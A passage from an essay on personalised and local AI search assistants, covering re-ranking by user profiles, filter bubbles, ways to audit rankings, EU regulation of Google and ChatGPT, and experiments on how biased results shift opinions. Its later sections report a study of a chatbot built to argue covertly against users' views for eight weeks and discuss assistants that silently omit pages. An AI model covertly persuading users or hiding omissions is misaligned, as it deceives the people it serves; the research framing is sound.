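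Provider-side personalisation can greatly improve search results. In a test of a shop's search engine, *Taxonomy-based Negative Sampling In Personalized Semantic Search for E-commerce* (2025) found that personalisation raised the share of relevant products in the first eight results from 39% to 77% for narrowly worded queries. Shoppers often buy the same kinds of thing again, so the gain is probably smaller for a question that someone asks only once.

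A lack of data can be an obstacle to local personalisation even when the model is small enough to run on the device. *Robust Fusion of Semantic and Behavioural Signals for LLM Reranking* (2026) describes a re-ranker for music, podcasts and audiobooks with only 0.6 billion parameters, which a phone could run. But the model represents each item with codes derived from data on the behaviour of the platform's users, which outsiders do not have.

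A general language model that reads the pages itself can partly make up for this. Lazar and colleagues cite research in which profiles written in ordinary language performed about as well as matrix factorisation, a standard method that predicts one person's ratings from many people's. They also acknowledge that language models have not yet been shown to be able to track one person's preferences over a long period.

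### A simple re-ranking formula

An assistant could combine the question and the profile like this:

score = (1 − *w*) × relevance + *w* × match with the profile

Relevance is how well a page answers the question, and match is how well it fits the profile, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight *w*, also from 0 to 1, sets how much the profile counts. At 0 the assistant ignores the profile, and at 1 it ignores the question.

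A language model can estimate how well a page matches a user's profile. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) prompted a model with a person's written preferences and an article to estimate the probability that the person would want to read it. Suppose the employee's profile says: "I want plain advice written for employees. I don't want discouraging stories while I'm ill." The assistant has found four pages.

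| Page | Relevance | Match | Score at *w* = 0.1 | Score at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling that upheld a similar dismissal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 (first) | 0.42 (fourth) |
| Government guidance | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.79 (second) | 0.74 (second) |
| Trade union's guide | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.72 (third) | 0.82 (first) |
| Forum post by someone who kept her job | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.44 (fourth) | 0.64 (third) |

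At the higher weight, the ruling scores 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. Although it is the most relevant page, it comes last, behind a stranger's reassuring story, as it does whenever *w* is above about 0.42. If the assistant writes its answer from the top three pages, the employee could meet her manager believing the law is entirely on her side.

She can catch the problem if the assistant shows both numbers beside each page, since a relevance of 0.9 in last place is easy to spot. She could then move a slider to lower *w*, or open the profile and delete its second sentence. If the deletion raised the ruling's match to 0.5 and changed nothing else, the ruling would score 0.66 and take third place even with *w* at 0.6. She could also tell the assistant to ignore the profile for legal and medical questions. Lazar and colleagues suggest treating some preferences as near-absolute constraints and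 others as softer. For example, "no sales pages" could be a filter, while a preference for plain language could just affect the match.

The slider's value can be misleading, though. If every page has a relevance between 0.8 and 0.9 while the profile matches range from 0 to 1, the profile can determine most of the order even when *w* is only 0.2. Commercial re-rankers may have no such weight to adjust. The audio platform's model, for instance, takes the query, the candidate and the user's history together as input and produces a single score.

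### A search assistant in the browser

*In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2026) describes a Firefox extension that learns from its user's searches without sending its records to a server. It stores the user's queries, the results they click and the time they spend on each page in the browser's database. The user can switch off the logging or delete the log.

A small neural network uses these records to predict what she will do next, such as clicking the third result or making her query more specific. A language model with about 2.7 billion parameters, which also runs in the browser, turns the prediction into a written suggestion. If she accepts it, the extension slightly raises the probability of the predicted action in similar situations, and if she discards it, the extension lowers that probability. The extension makes no suggestion when her next step seems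 obvious or when the network is very unsure.

The network needs initial data, so Zerhoudi and Granitzer first trained it on AOL's query log, the same log that exposed Thelma Arnold. The extension keeps its user's searches private, but it depends on searches that other people never agreed to share.

Eighteen people from a university, aged 21 to 32, used the extension on their own laptops for three weeks. In the first week it only recorded what they did, and in the other two it also made suggestions. The personalised network predicted the next action correctly 38.7% of the time, compared with 31.2% for the better of two generic versions. Participants accepted 36.4% of the suggestions. The average session fell from 6.8 queries to 5.2, and the average query grew from 3.5 words to 4.1.

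The improvement in prediction shows that a device can learn something about one person in two weeks. The shorter sessions are weaker evidence, because no separate group went without suggestions throughout. Participants may have had easier things to look up in the later weeks, or settled for worse answers. The extension also leaves the ranking to the search engine, which still receives every query. Since the extension learns only from whether people accept or discard its suggestions, its profile reflects what they choose better than what they would want on reflection.

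### Local personalisation for advertisers

A profile on the user's device can also serve advertisers. *PriCoRec* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for choosing ads, developed by researchers at University College Dublin and Huawei. Privacy rules increasingly keep details such as age and gender off companies' servers, but the system can still use them by processing them on the device.

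The system divides the work much as hybrid search does. Servers find 1,000 candidate ads and cut them to 100 without using the person's sensitive details, such as age, gender or occupation. The device then ranks the 100 with a smaller model that can use those details. Because the servers lack them, training also rewards variety in the shortlist, so that the device has different kinds of ad to choose from.

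Liu and colleagues tested PriCoRec on three public datasets of past clicks, and it beat five other methods under the same restrictions. On data from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, the device's top ten included 21.7% of the ads that people had clicked, compared with 17.4% for the next best method. The device's part of the work took about half a millisecond.

The tests also measured how many of the clicked ads were on the shortlist of 100 sent to the device. On the Taobao data, 68% were. In the other two datasets only about half were, and the device never received the rest.

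PriCoRec protects only some of the data. In two of the three datasets, the servers could still use records of people's past behaviour, including their shopping. Liu and colleagues have not yet compared PriCoRec's ranking quality with that of a fully cloud-based system, so it is unknown how much keeping the other details on the device reduces that quality.

In PriCoRec, a good match is an ad the user is likely to click, and Liu and colleagues describe no way for her to change that definition. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar use of local AI, in which a model on the phone predicts a shopper's next query from her clicks, favourites and purchases. Such systems can keep some data off a company's servers and still make their users easier to sell to. A profile serves the user only if she, or someone loyal to her, decides what counts as a good match.

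### Filter bubbles in ordinary search

Even a loyal assistant could match results so closely to a person's views that she rarely sees any others. The activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" for this in 2011. The term refers to choices that software makes for people, whereas selective exposure is people's own tendency to choose information they already agree with.

*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) tried to separate the two. Around the American elections of 2018 and 2020, several hundred volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded which results Google showed them. The researchers also collected records of what the volunteers opened. Each news site had a score from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table gives the difference in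 average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the Google results they saw | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they opened from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The difference in what Google showed the two sides in 2020 was similar to the gap between The Washington Post and The New York Times. Participants' search words and demographics largely explained even this small difference. Google showed the two sides more similar news than they chose for themselves.

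The scores apply to whole sites, so the study could not detect whether Google showed the two sides different articles from the same newspaper. Older audits had more mixed results. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) summarises two of them. In one, with 200 users, personalisation changed 11.7% of Google's results. In the other, Google News tended to reinforce the presumed politics of simulated users.

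### Selective exposure in AI search

People may search more one-sidedly with a chatbot than with web search. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research a disputed topic, such as whether to forgive student debt. Some used web search and others used a chatbot based on GPT-4, and both tools drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents. For each person, the researchers subtracted the share of queries that went against the person's existing view from the share that favoured it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points with web search and 15 to 16 with the chatbot, whether or not the chatbot linked to its sources.

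After the search, chatbot users also showed a stronger preference for an article that agreed with them over one that disagreed. But their attitudes to the topic had not changed significantly, and their essays were no more one-sided than the web searchers'.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave some people a chatbot biased towards their own view. With it, 42.9% of their queries were one-sided, compared with 15.6% for people using a neutral chatbot. A chatbot biased against their view reduced the share only slightly, to 12.3%. Participants noticed when the chatbot disagreed with them, but did not rate the agreeable one as significantly more biased than the neutral one. The employee might find it just as hard to notice that her profile favours pages she agrees with.

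The sessions were short and used a 2023 model, and current chatbots may behave differently. But the extra bias with the neutral chatbot seems to come from how people phrase things in conversation, so running the chatbot on a laptop would probably not remove it.

Search words can narrow results even without a profile. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. People tended to choose search words that reflected what they already believed, and the results then supported that belief. Among students randomly assigned to search for the health benefits of caffeine, 52% chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of those assigned to search for its risks. Answers from ChatGPT had similar effects on beliefs, even though they mentioned the opposing view. When asked about their motives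 in two of the studies, only 8% and 11% of participants said they had been trying to confirm what they believed.

A second search by the user did not help. Asking people beforehand to imagine the opposite search roughly halved the difference in beliefs between the two groups. Broadening the results also changed what people believed, and they found the broader results just as useful and relevant. The same was true of a chatbot told to cover several perspectives in about 250 words. Most of these studies used topics such as caffeine, on which few people have strong feelings. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) cites research in which people with strong views engaged less with opposing views and seldom changed their minds.

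An AI system can also narrow results in the same way for everyone. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on 11,000 real queries. About 40 of the 100 sites cited most by GPT-4o-mini with search were also in Google's top 100. It took almost nothing from social media and used 40% fewer tentative words such as "perhaps" than the same model without search. *Answer Bubbles* did not study personalisation, but its results suggest that a local assistant with a single search service may give a narrow view however well its owner writes her profile.

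Reading fewer sources does not always lead to worse decisions. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had to pick the best of several options. Those who used ChatGPT visited fewer websites than those who used Google, but their choices were no worse.

### Whether user control widens or narrows the results

Lazar and colleagues think that fears of a filter bubble around personal agents are exaggerated. People can already confine themselves to sources they agree with, but most don't. Users can also tell an agent to include variety. The employee could write "always show me the strongest case against me" in her profile once, and the assistant would apply it to every search, even when she is tired and wants reassurance. This is closer to the broader results that worked in Leung and Urminsky's studies than to the reminders, which only partly worked.

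However, people who choose their own rules might get calmer results with fewer opposing views. Robertson and colleagues found that people's own choices were more partisan than the results Google showed them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that ranking posts by stated preferences reduces hostility but could show people more content that reinforces their existing beliefs.

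People also can't ask for things they don't know exist. In an experiment with a catalogue of live events, *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) found that people did worse with a chatbot alone than with ordinary filters, and about as well with both together as with filters alone. Chatbot users had to guess what the catalogue contained, and their guesses shaped the results. An empty box for preferences has the same weakness, so an assistant would do better to suggest kinds of source that the user might want. Fully local search is even more limited because it covers only what is already on the laptop.

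Most of the evidence for narrowing concerns what people choose on their own, while the best evidence for widening concerns what they accept when software broadens their results. Few people change their settings, so the defaults will probably matter more than the controls. An assistant that starts with a low *w* and includes some opposing pages could well widen what its owner sees. One that raises *w* as it learns from her clicks would probably narrow it. Field experiments that reorder people's feeds can test such defaults more directly.

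### Moving a profile to another assistant

A user who has spent a year correcting her profile will not want to start again with a different assistant. How easily she can move the profile depends on its form. She can copy a page of written preferences into almost any assistant, but she can move a log of queries and clicks only if the new assistant can read the file.

Habits that a model has learned from the log are much harder to move. The Firefox extension stores its user's habits as small changes to the numbers in one neural network, and those changes are useless in a network with a different design. The new assistant would have to learn her habits again from the log, if she had kept it. Memories stored as embeddings have a similar problem, because computing new embeddings with a different model requires the original text.

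People who leave a cloud assistant can ask it to write out what it remembers about them, then paste the result into a new assistant. Anthropic, for example, supports this for people who switch to its assistant Claude. The user can't easily tell whether the result is complete.

European data protection law gives people the right to receive the data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form. Regulators interpret this to include records of people's activity, such as their search history, but not the conclusions a company has drawn from it. Those conclusions may be much of what made the old assistant useful. Laws that require competing services to work together don't yet solve this problem. Lazar and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU's requirement covered only messaging apps, and that a similar American bill, the ACCESS Act, was still a proposal.

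Even a written profile may work differently after the move. Another model might interpret "plain advice" differently, or spread its relevance scores differently, so that a *w* of 0.1 has more effect than before. The employee can check this by asking both assistants a few old questions and comparing the order of the results. Before she copies the profile, she should read it and delete anything the new assistant doesn't need, such as an old guess about her illness.

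## Checking how results were ranked

The sixth premise is that the user can check how her assistant ranked the results. A profile that she can read shows her which preferences the assistant had, but not whether it followed them. To find that out, someone has to audit the ranking, which means testing it systematically. An audit can ask four questions:

- What did the system show?
- What did it leave out?
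- Why did it choose this order?
- Does it show different people different results?

Suppose the employee's results do not include the trade union's guide to dismissal. She can't tell from her screen whether the provider never had the guide, ranked it fortieth or removed it, or whether a colleague would have seen it. Who can find out depends on where the ranking ran.

| | User | Researcher | Regulator |
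|---|---|---|---|
| Fully remote search | What it showed her | What it shows in tests, some omissions, and differences between people | Parts of all four, if the law lets it demand internal records |
| Confidential computing | What it showed her | The same as for fully remote search, plus which software ran if the company publishes it | The company's ranking rules, but no record of individual results |
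| Hybrid search | What it showed her, which candidates her device rejected, and what changes their order | The same, on a copy of her set-up; differences between people only if they share records | The provider's part from the provider; the device's part only from the software's maker or the user |
| Fully local search | What it showed her, which of her files it passed over, and what changes their order | The same, on a copy of the software with test files | Only what the software's maker or the user can supply |

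Confidential computing involves a trade-off between privacy and accountability. If the server deletes every request, as Apple's does, nobody can obtain old requests with a warrant, but investigators also can't use them to check whether the service treated some users unfairly.

### Studying a provider from outside

Researchers have three main ways to audit a search engine without the provider's help. The simplest is to send a fixed list of queries to one or more engines and compare the results. *How alt-tech users evaluate search engines* (Williams and Carley, 2025) reports that audits of this kind have found that Google returns the most reliable English-language results on highly politicised topics. Researchers can use this method to see how engines differ and how they change over time. They can also find omissions, for example if the union's guide is near the top on Bing but missing from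 Google's first hundred results. However, they see only the results sent to their own computers, which may differ from what the employee would have seen.

Another method uses simulated users. Two programs build up browsing histories typical of different kinds of people, then send the same query at the same moment from the same place. If their results differ by more than those of two programs with identical histories, the history probably caused the difference. Real people's histories are messier, however, and a provider may treat a program differently if it detects one.

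Researchers can also ask volunteers to donate records of their searches, as Robertson and colleagues did with their browser extension. These records show what real people saw. But volunteers may not be typical, and because they type different words, it is hard to separate the effect of the engine's ranking from the effect of their search terms.

None of these methods shows why an engine ranked results as it did. *Navigating the Shift*, a 2026 comparison of AI systems with Google, illustrates the difficulty. Chen, Wang and colleagues sent 1,000 questions such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones" to Google and four AI systems that could search the web. For each question, they divided the number of websites that appeared in both Google's top ten results and the AI system's citations by the number that appeared in either. If Google's ten results come from ten sites and an assistant cites five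 sites, two of which are also among Google's ten, the overlap is 2/13, or 15%.

The average overlap with Google was 15.2% for Perplexity Sonar Pro, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.0% for GPT-4o. The measure exaggerates the differences between the systems, because an assistant that took all five of its sites from Google's top ten would still score only 50%. Huang and colleagues compared the most-used sites across all their queries combined and found much more overlap.

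Gemini's score is the most puzzling, because Gemini was using Google's own search. It may have rewritten the questions, read further down the results or rejected most of what it found, but the comparison can't show which.

Chen and colleagues also classified the sources for 300 questions about consumer electronics. Forums and other social sites made up 34% of Google's sources, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's and 1% of Claude's. If the same were true of questions about work, the employee would be less likely to find former colleagues' accounts of her employer through an AI system than through Google. The AI systems also cited newer pages. For cars, their typical page was 148 to 217 days old, compared with 493 days for Google's, although the researchers could date fewer than half of Google's pages.

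### The European decision on Google's own services

A regulator can demand information that no outside test would produce. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission found that Google had broken the Digital Markets Act by favouring its own services over rivals' in search results. The decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), followed an investigation of more than two years.

The Commission used a three-part test, according to PPC Land, which read all 153 pages. A Google service met the test if it was distinct from the search engine and appeared in its results, if similar services from other companies also appeared there, and if Google treated its own service better. Nine services met the test, including shopping, flights, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games.

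"Better" covered everything that makes a result prominent, including how often it appears, how much information it shows, and whether it has pictures or buttons. A search for a product could bring up Google's own shopping unit, with prices, ratings and delivery costs, as well as a "Products" tab at the top of the page. A rival comparison site could get an enhanced box but no tab of its own.

Anyone could photograph such a page, but the Commission also had to show that these units were separate services and not just attractively presented search results. To do so, it relied partly on how Google built them, which it could study through four formal requests for information, ten meetings and Google's yearly compliance reports.

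| Service | What anyone could see | What was hard to establish from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping ads | A prominent unit with pictures and prices | The unit appears only if Google expects it to do better than the text ads it would replace |
| Hotels | An interactive map, a calendar and filters | Comparison sites had to be on an internal Google list to get some of the more prominent displays |
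| Sports | A panel of scores and tables | Most of the data came from a particular group of licensed suppliers, not from searching the web |
| Games | A playable game above the links | Google wrote the games itself |

An outside audit could have shown that Google's hotel unit was more prominent than a rival's link, but not that the rival was missing from an internal list. Outsiders still can't check all the evidence, because the published decision leaves out confidential information. Google (2025) has complained that companies under investigation never see everything either, because their lawyers can read the Commission's file only under restrictive conditions.

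The law forbids the unequal treatment itself, so the Commission needed no evidence of harm and did not try to show that users had received worse results. Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the outcome "product degradation" and said that Europeans love features such as instant pricing (Fortune, 2026). He may be right about some of these features, but users who like Google's hotel map may not have seen a better one.

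Google had 60 days to comply, and could do so either by giving rivals' services the same prominence as its own or by taking the extra prominence away from its own. If it does neither, the European Commission can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. The Commission said Google had already begun testing changes for shopping, hotels and flights. Researchers can check the results with fixed queries, because equal prominence is visible on the page.

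The decision does not cover Google's AI answers, although Google has proposed ways to apply the same principles to them. These answers will be harder to audit because they can favour a service through slightly warmer wording, which is more difficult to measure than the screen space a hotel unit takes up.

### Access to providers' data under the Digital Services Act

Researchers in Europe can now ask for some internal data too. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate EU law, places extra duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two kinds of access.

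The first covers data already public on the service, which providers must supply without undue delay. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal data, but they don't have to work at a university.

The second covers internal data and has stricter requirements. Researchers must belong to a research institution and publish their results free of charge. They apply to a national regulator, which normally has 80 working days to send the company a formal request or explain why it won't. The company can ask for changes, for example because the data does not exist. Commercial concerns don't automatically justify a refusal, but they may lead the regulator to require researchers to work in a secure environment that the data never leaves. Companies should publish catalogues of their data, but researchers can also request data not listed in them.

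This route opened in October 2025 and has been slow to produce anything. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, mostly about social media, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, made one of the earliest requests. It wants to know how many people still visit websites after Google shows them an AI summary, and only Google has complete figures on that.

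ChatGPT will soon come under the same rules. The Commission designated it a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 because its search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that its new duties start in January 2027. They argue that OpenAI will have to assess how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers, and that outside researchers will be able to study this too.

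Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI's new duties also include independent audits. Article 37 of the DSA requires an audit at least once a year, which the company pays for, to check whether it meets its duties under the DSA.

The DSA deals with systemic risks, such as threats to elections, public health or consumer protection. A researcher could use it to study whether ChatGPT underuses trade unions as sources across thousands of questions about work, but the employee can't use it to find out why ChatGPT left out one guide. It also doesn't help much with local assistants. In hybrid search, the index may belong to a company large enough to be covered, but no provider holds a record of what the user's laptop did with the candidates.

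### Rerunning a ranking on the user's device

The laptop can keep that record itself. This allows a kind of test that the user of a cloud service can't normally run, because she never sees all the candidates and the provider may change the model or its hidden instructions between one attempt and the next. On her own device she, or more likely a button in the software, can do the following:

1. Save everything that went into the ranking. This means the question, the candidate pages in the order they arrived, the text that the model read from each page, the full prompt including her profile, the exact model file, the software version and the settings. The settings include the temperature, which controls how much randomness the model uses, and the seed that starts its random numbers.
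2. Rerun the ranking several times without changing anything. If the order varies anyway, a later change means something only if it is larger than this variation.
3. Change one thing. She could shuffle the candidates, remove her profile, or exchange two publishers' names and leave the rest of the text alone.
4. Compare the new order with the old one.

Suppose the assistant ranked the government guidance first, the union's guide second and a law firm's page third. The user suspects that the model ranks unions highly whatever they write, so she swaps the names of the union and the law firm.

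| Place | Original order | New order if the model judges only the text | New order if the model judges only the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Government guidance | Government guidance | Government guidance |
| Second | Union's text, union's name | Union's text, law firm's name | Law firm's text, union's name |
| Third | Law firm's text, law firm's name | Law firm's text, union's name | Union's text, law firm's name |

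In the last column, two of the three texts have moved by one place, an average of 0.67 places per text. One question is weak evidence, since the two pages may have been almost equally good. If she repeats the test on 20 saved questions and the text with the union's name ranks higher in 18 of them, whichever text that is, the name is clearly affecting the ranking.

Rerunning retrieval can realistically give exactly the same results. In tests by Zerhoudi and colleagues, cheap and expensive laptops gave identical scores because the retrieval methods involve no randomness. A language model's output is less predictable because, even at a temperature of zero, different processors can round numbers differently, and a tiny difference can occasionally change a word and everything after it.

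### Tests of language models as rankers

Chen and colleagues ran a similar procedure on GPT-4o. They gave it extracts from web pages, asked it to rank products or firms, and then changed the extracts. Some questions were about well-known subjects, such as family cars, and others were about obscure ones, such as family lawyers in Toronto. The table shows how many places each item moved on average.

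| Change | Well-known subjects | Obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the extracts | 2.30 | 4.15 |
| Shuffling them, with the model told to use only the extracts | 1.52 | 0.46 |
| Exchanging two names throughout the extracts | 2.60 | 4.63 |

Chen and colleagues describe the rankings of well-known subjects as highly stable. That seems generous, because randomly shuffling a list of ten moves each item by only 3.3 places on average. The average for obscure subjects is higher than 3.3, so it may also reflect longer lists or items that dropped out.

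The results for exchanged names are also hard to interpret. If the model followed the text, the two items would trade places and nothing else would move. The average item would then move less than two places, however long the list was. Both figures are higher, so other items must have moved too. Chen and colleagues chose settings that limit randomness, but they do not report how much the order changed when the input stayed the same, which is why the second step of the procedure matters.

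The clearest finding is that telling the model to use only the extracts cut the movement for obscure subjects from 4.15 places to 0.46. The employee's question about her employer also concerns an obscure subject, so the same instruction could make her assistant's ranking depend much less on the order in which the provider's results arrive, though the ranking could still be poor.

Chen and colleagues also asked the model to compare items two at a time and built a second ranking from the results. The second ranking nearly matched the original for well-known subjects, but for obscure ones it reversed the order of about 22% of the pairs.

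The model also drew on its memory. On average, 16% of the items it ranked for well-known subjects were in none of the extracts. When it ranked car makers, Toyota was missing from the extracts for 6% of the lists that included it, and Infiniti for 73%. An assistant can easily check for this by flagging any item missing from its saved candidates.

In 2025 Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich tested bias by source more directly. They had four language models rate how far they agreed with a large set of short texts. When no author was named, the models mostly agreed with one another. When the researchers attributed the same texts to a Chinese author, the ratings fell, even for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A ranker that reads the author's name could have the same bias, although ranking search results is a different task from rating a text.

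### What a rerun cannot explain

A rerun can show that the union's name moved a page up the ranking, but not how the model got from the name to the order, because the calculation consists of billions of multiplications that mean nothing to a reader individually. The user can ask the model to explain the order, but it will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the calculation. Researchers can examine the internal workings of an open-weight model, which they can't do with a closed one, but their methods are still unreliable.

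Some slants won't show up in any of the changes she thinks of making. If the model learned in training to favor the confident style of a sales page, swapping names won't reveal it, because the style stays with the text. She could run the same candidates through a second model from another developer. If the two rankings differ, at least one model is applying a preference she didn't ask for, but she won't know which. Matching rankings wouldn't rule out a slant, because two models trained on much the same web pages may share it.

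A rerun also shows her nothing about the pages the provider left out of the candidates. If she searches for the union's guide by its title and it comes up at once, the provider has the page and ranked it low for her first query, but she still won't know why.

The saved record is also sensitive. It contains her question, her profile and passages from her files, so anyone who opens it learns about her illness. The assistant could delete these records after a few days unless she wants to run a test.

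### Losing the public record

Private assistants could leave society knowing less about how search results are ranked, even if each user can check her own assistant. Journalists, academics and competitors can all send queries to one large search engine, compare the results and complain. The Commission could build a case against Google because millions of people saw much the same pages. If millions of people use private assistants, nobody sees more than a small part of what the assistants show. A popular model might rank unions' advice below law firms' for everyone who loses a job, but each user would see only her own slightly worse list.

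This is a serious objection, though the public record is already shrinking. Chatbots on companies' servers write a different answer for each conversation, and outsiders can't see those answers either. Unlike with local assistants, though, the company has the answers and a regulator can demand them.

Shared test sets could replace part of what is lost. A consumer group could publish a few hundred questions, each with a fixed set of candidate pages, and run them on the most popular local assistants. Everyone who downloads the same open-weight model has the same file, so one test covers every user who keeps the default settings. In this respect, a local model is easier to study than a cloud service, which can change overnight. But the test set would not cover people's own profiles and instructions, and developers might train their models to do well on it.

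Users could also donate logs, although AOL's release showed how dangerous a file of searches can be. A safer way is for each device to answer a single question with some deliberate noise. For example, researchers might want to know how often a government page appears in the top three results for questions about employment law. Each device flips a virtual coin. If it lands heads, the device reports the truth. If it lands tails, the device flips again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

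No single report reveals what a user saw, because it may have come from the second flip, but researchers can still estimate the true share from the total. If 40% of 10,000 devices report "yes", the second flip accounts for about 25 percentage points. The other 15 come from the half of the devices that reported the truth, so the true share is about 30%, give or take two points. The protection weakens if a device answers the same question repeatedly. The method is also limited to questions researchers thought to ask.

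### Audits that look for agreement

People sometimes audit search engines for reasons other than checking their accuracy. Williams and Carley studied comments on "Politically Incorrect", a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where many users hold far-right views. They found 1,218 comments from 2018 to 2024 that compared at least three search engines and recommended one or more.

Many of these users sent the same query to several engines and compared the results, much as researchers do, but they had different standards for a good result. One tried the query "vaccine injuries" on ten engines and complained that Google returned fact-checkers. Others counted the non-white people in image results and preferred the engine that showed the fewest. Yandex, a Russian search engine whose owners have close ties to the Kremlin, was the top choice in 322 comments, more than any other engine. Google was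 the top choice in 139.

The numbers are approximate. A language model extracted the rankings, and it agreed with two human checkers about the winners less than they agreed with each other. The board's users are also far from typical. But the temptation to keep searching until you like the answer is common, and a local assistant makes it easier to give in. Someone who dislikes a search engine's results can only try another engine, whereas the owner of a local assistant can edit the prompt and rerun the search.

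The employee could do this without noticing. She might change her profile until the court ruling that upheld a similar dismissal drops out of the top results, and conclude that she has corrected a bias against employees. To guard against this, she can choose her test questions and decide what a good ranking would look like before she sees any results. Some of the questions should have answers that she already knows and doesn't like.

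## Who answers for what an assistant leaves out

The employee on sick leave can look up which pages her assistant rejected, but most people will rely on what it shows them and never check. How much this matters depends partly on how far the choice of pages can change what people think. Researchers have tested this with search results, social media feeds and chatbots.

### Experiments with search results

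In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, reports that biased search results shifted the voting preferences of 20% to 80% of undecided voters.

Those percentages are easy to misread. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) explains the measure and applies it to subjects other than elections. In one experiment, Americans with no strong beliefs about AI spent up to 15 minutes on an imitation of Google that offered 30 real web pages. One group saw the pages ordered from most to least favourable to AI, another saw the reverse order, and a third saw a mixture. Before searching, 124 of the 246 people in the first two groups held the view their results would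 favour. Afterwards, 155 did. Epstein and Li call this a 25% increase because the additional 31 people are a quarter of 124, but they are only about 13% of the 246. Similar experiments on fracking and on whether people are born gay produced increases of 30.9% and 17.8%.

Everyone could open all 30 pages, so the groups differed only in the order in which they saw them. Results hostile to AI shifted people's opinions about four times as far as favourable ones, and people who saw a mixture also became slightly more negative. About 38% of those shown biased results noticed the bias, but noticing may not help. In an earlier experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, the few who recognised the bias shifted further on average than everyone else.

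The conditions favoured a large effect. Participants knew little about AI or fracking, had no other source of information during the search and gave their opinions straight afterwards. Epstein also led both the original study and this replication. But people usually search more than once, and in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, support for the favoured candidate rose by 14.3% after one set of biased results and by 22.6% after three.

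An AI summary on a search results page can itself shift people's attitudes. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four disputed health topics. Some pages had a summary stressing benefits, some had one stressing harms, and some had none. The summaries moved people's attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) towards the side they stressed, and somewhat further when they were at the top of the page. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, people opened 21% fewer results when an answer box was added to biased results, but the shift in their votes did not increase significantly.

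### Experiments in everyday use

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested a filter on people's own feeds without the platform's help. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds and sent them to a server. A language model there looked for posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The reordered feed appeared about three seconds later.

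After three days without changes, the extension pushed such posts far down some people's feeds for a week. They saw 91% fewer of them than a comparison group, and their feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale. In a parallel experiment, the extension added such posts, and feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American feelings. Afterwards, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

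Results from chatbots are less alarming. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with web search and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then divided 3,160 users into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

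The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point shift by itself could be due to chance. The covert chatbot had few chances to raise the subject and did so in only 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, 40% of its users never encountered the subject. When the chatbot did raise it, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Its users also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

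None of these experiments tested an assistant that leaves out pages without telling the user. Such an assistant would not need to find a chance to raise the subject, because it would act only when the user had asked about it, and it would write nothing that might make her suspicious. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders can detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in the chatbot's replies, but an omission becomes visible only when somebody compares the reply with the pages. They also think that a chatbot drawing on biased sources could have larger effects than theirs did.

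But an omission gives people no argument for any position, and they learn about most political subjects from many places, so one missing page on a subject like basic income will probably make little difference. It could matter much more when someone looks up an unfamiliar subject once, has no view on it and acts on the answer the same day. The search experiments, which moved about 13 people in 100, come closest to that situation, and the employee's question about her dismissal is a good example.

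### How one answer differs from a list of results

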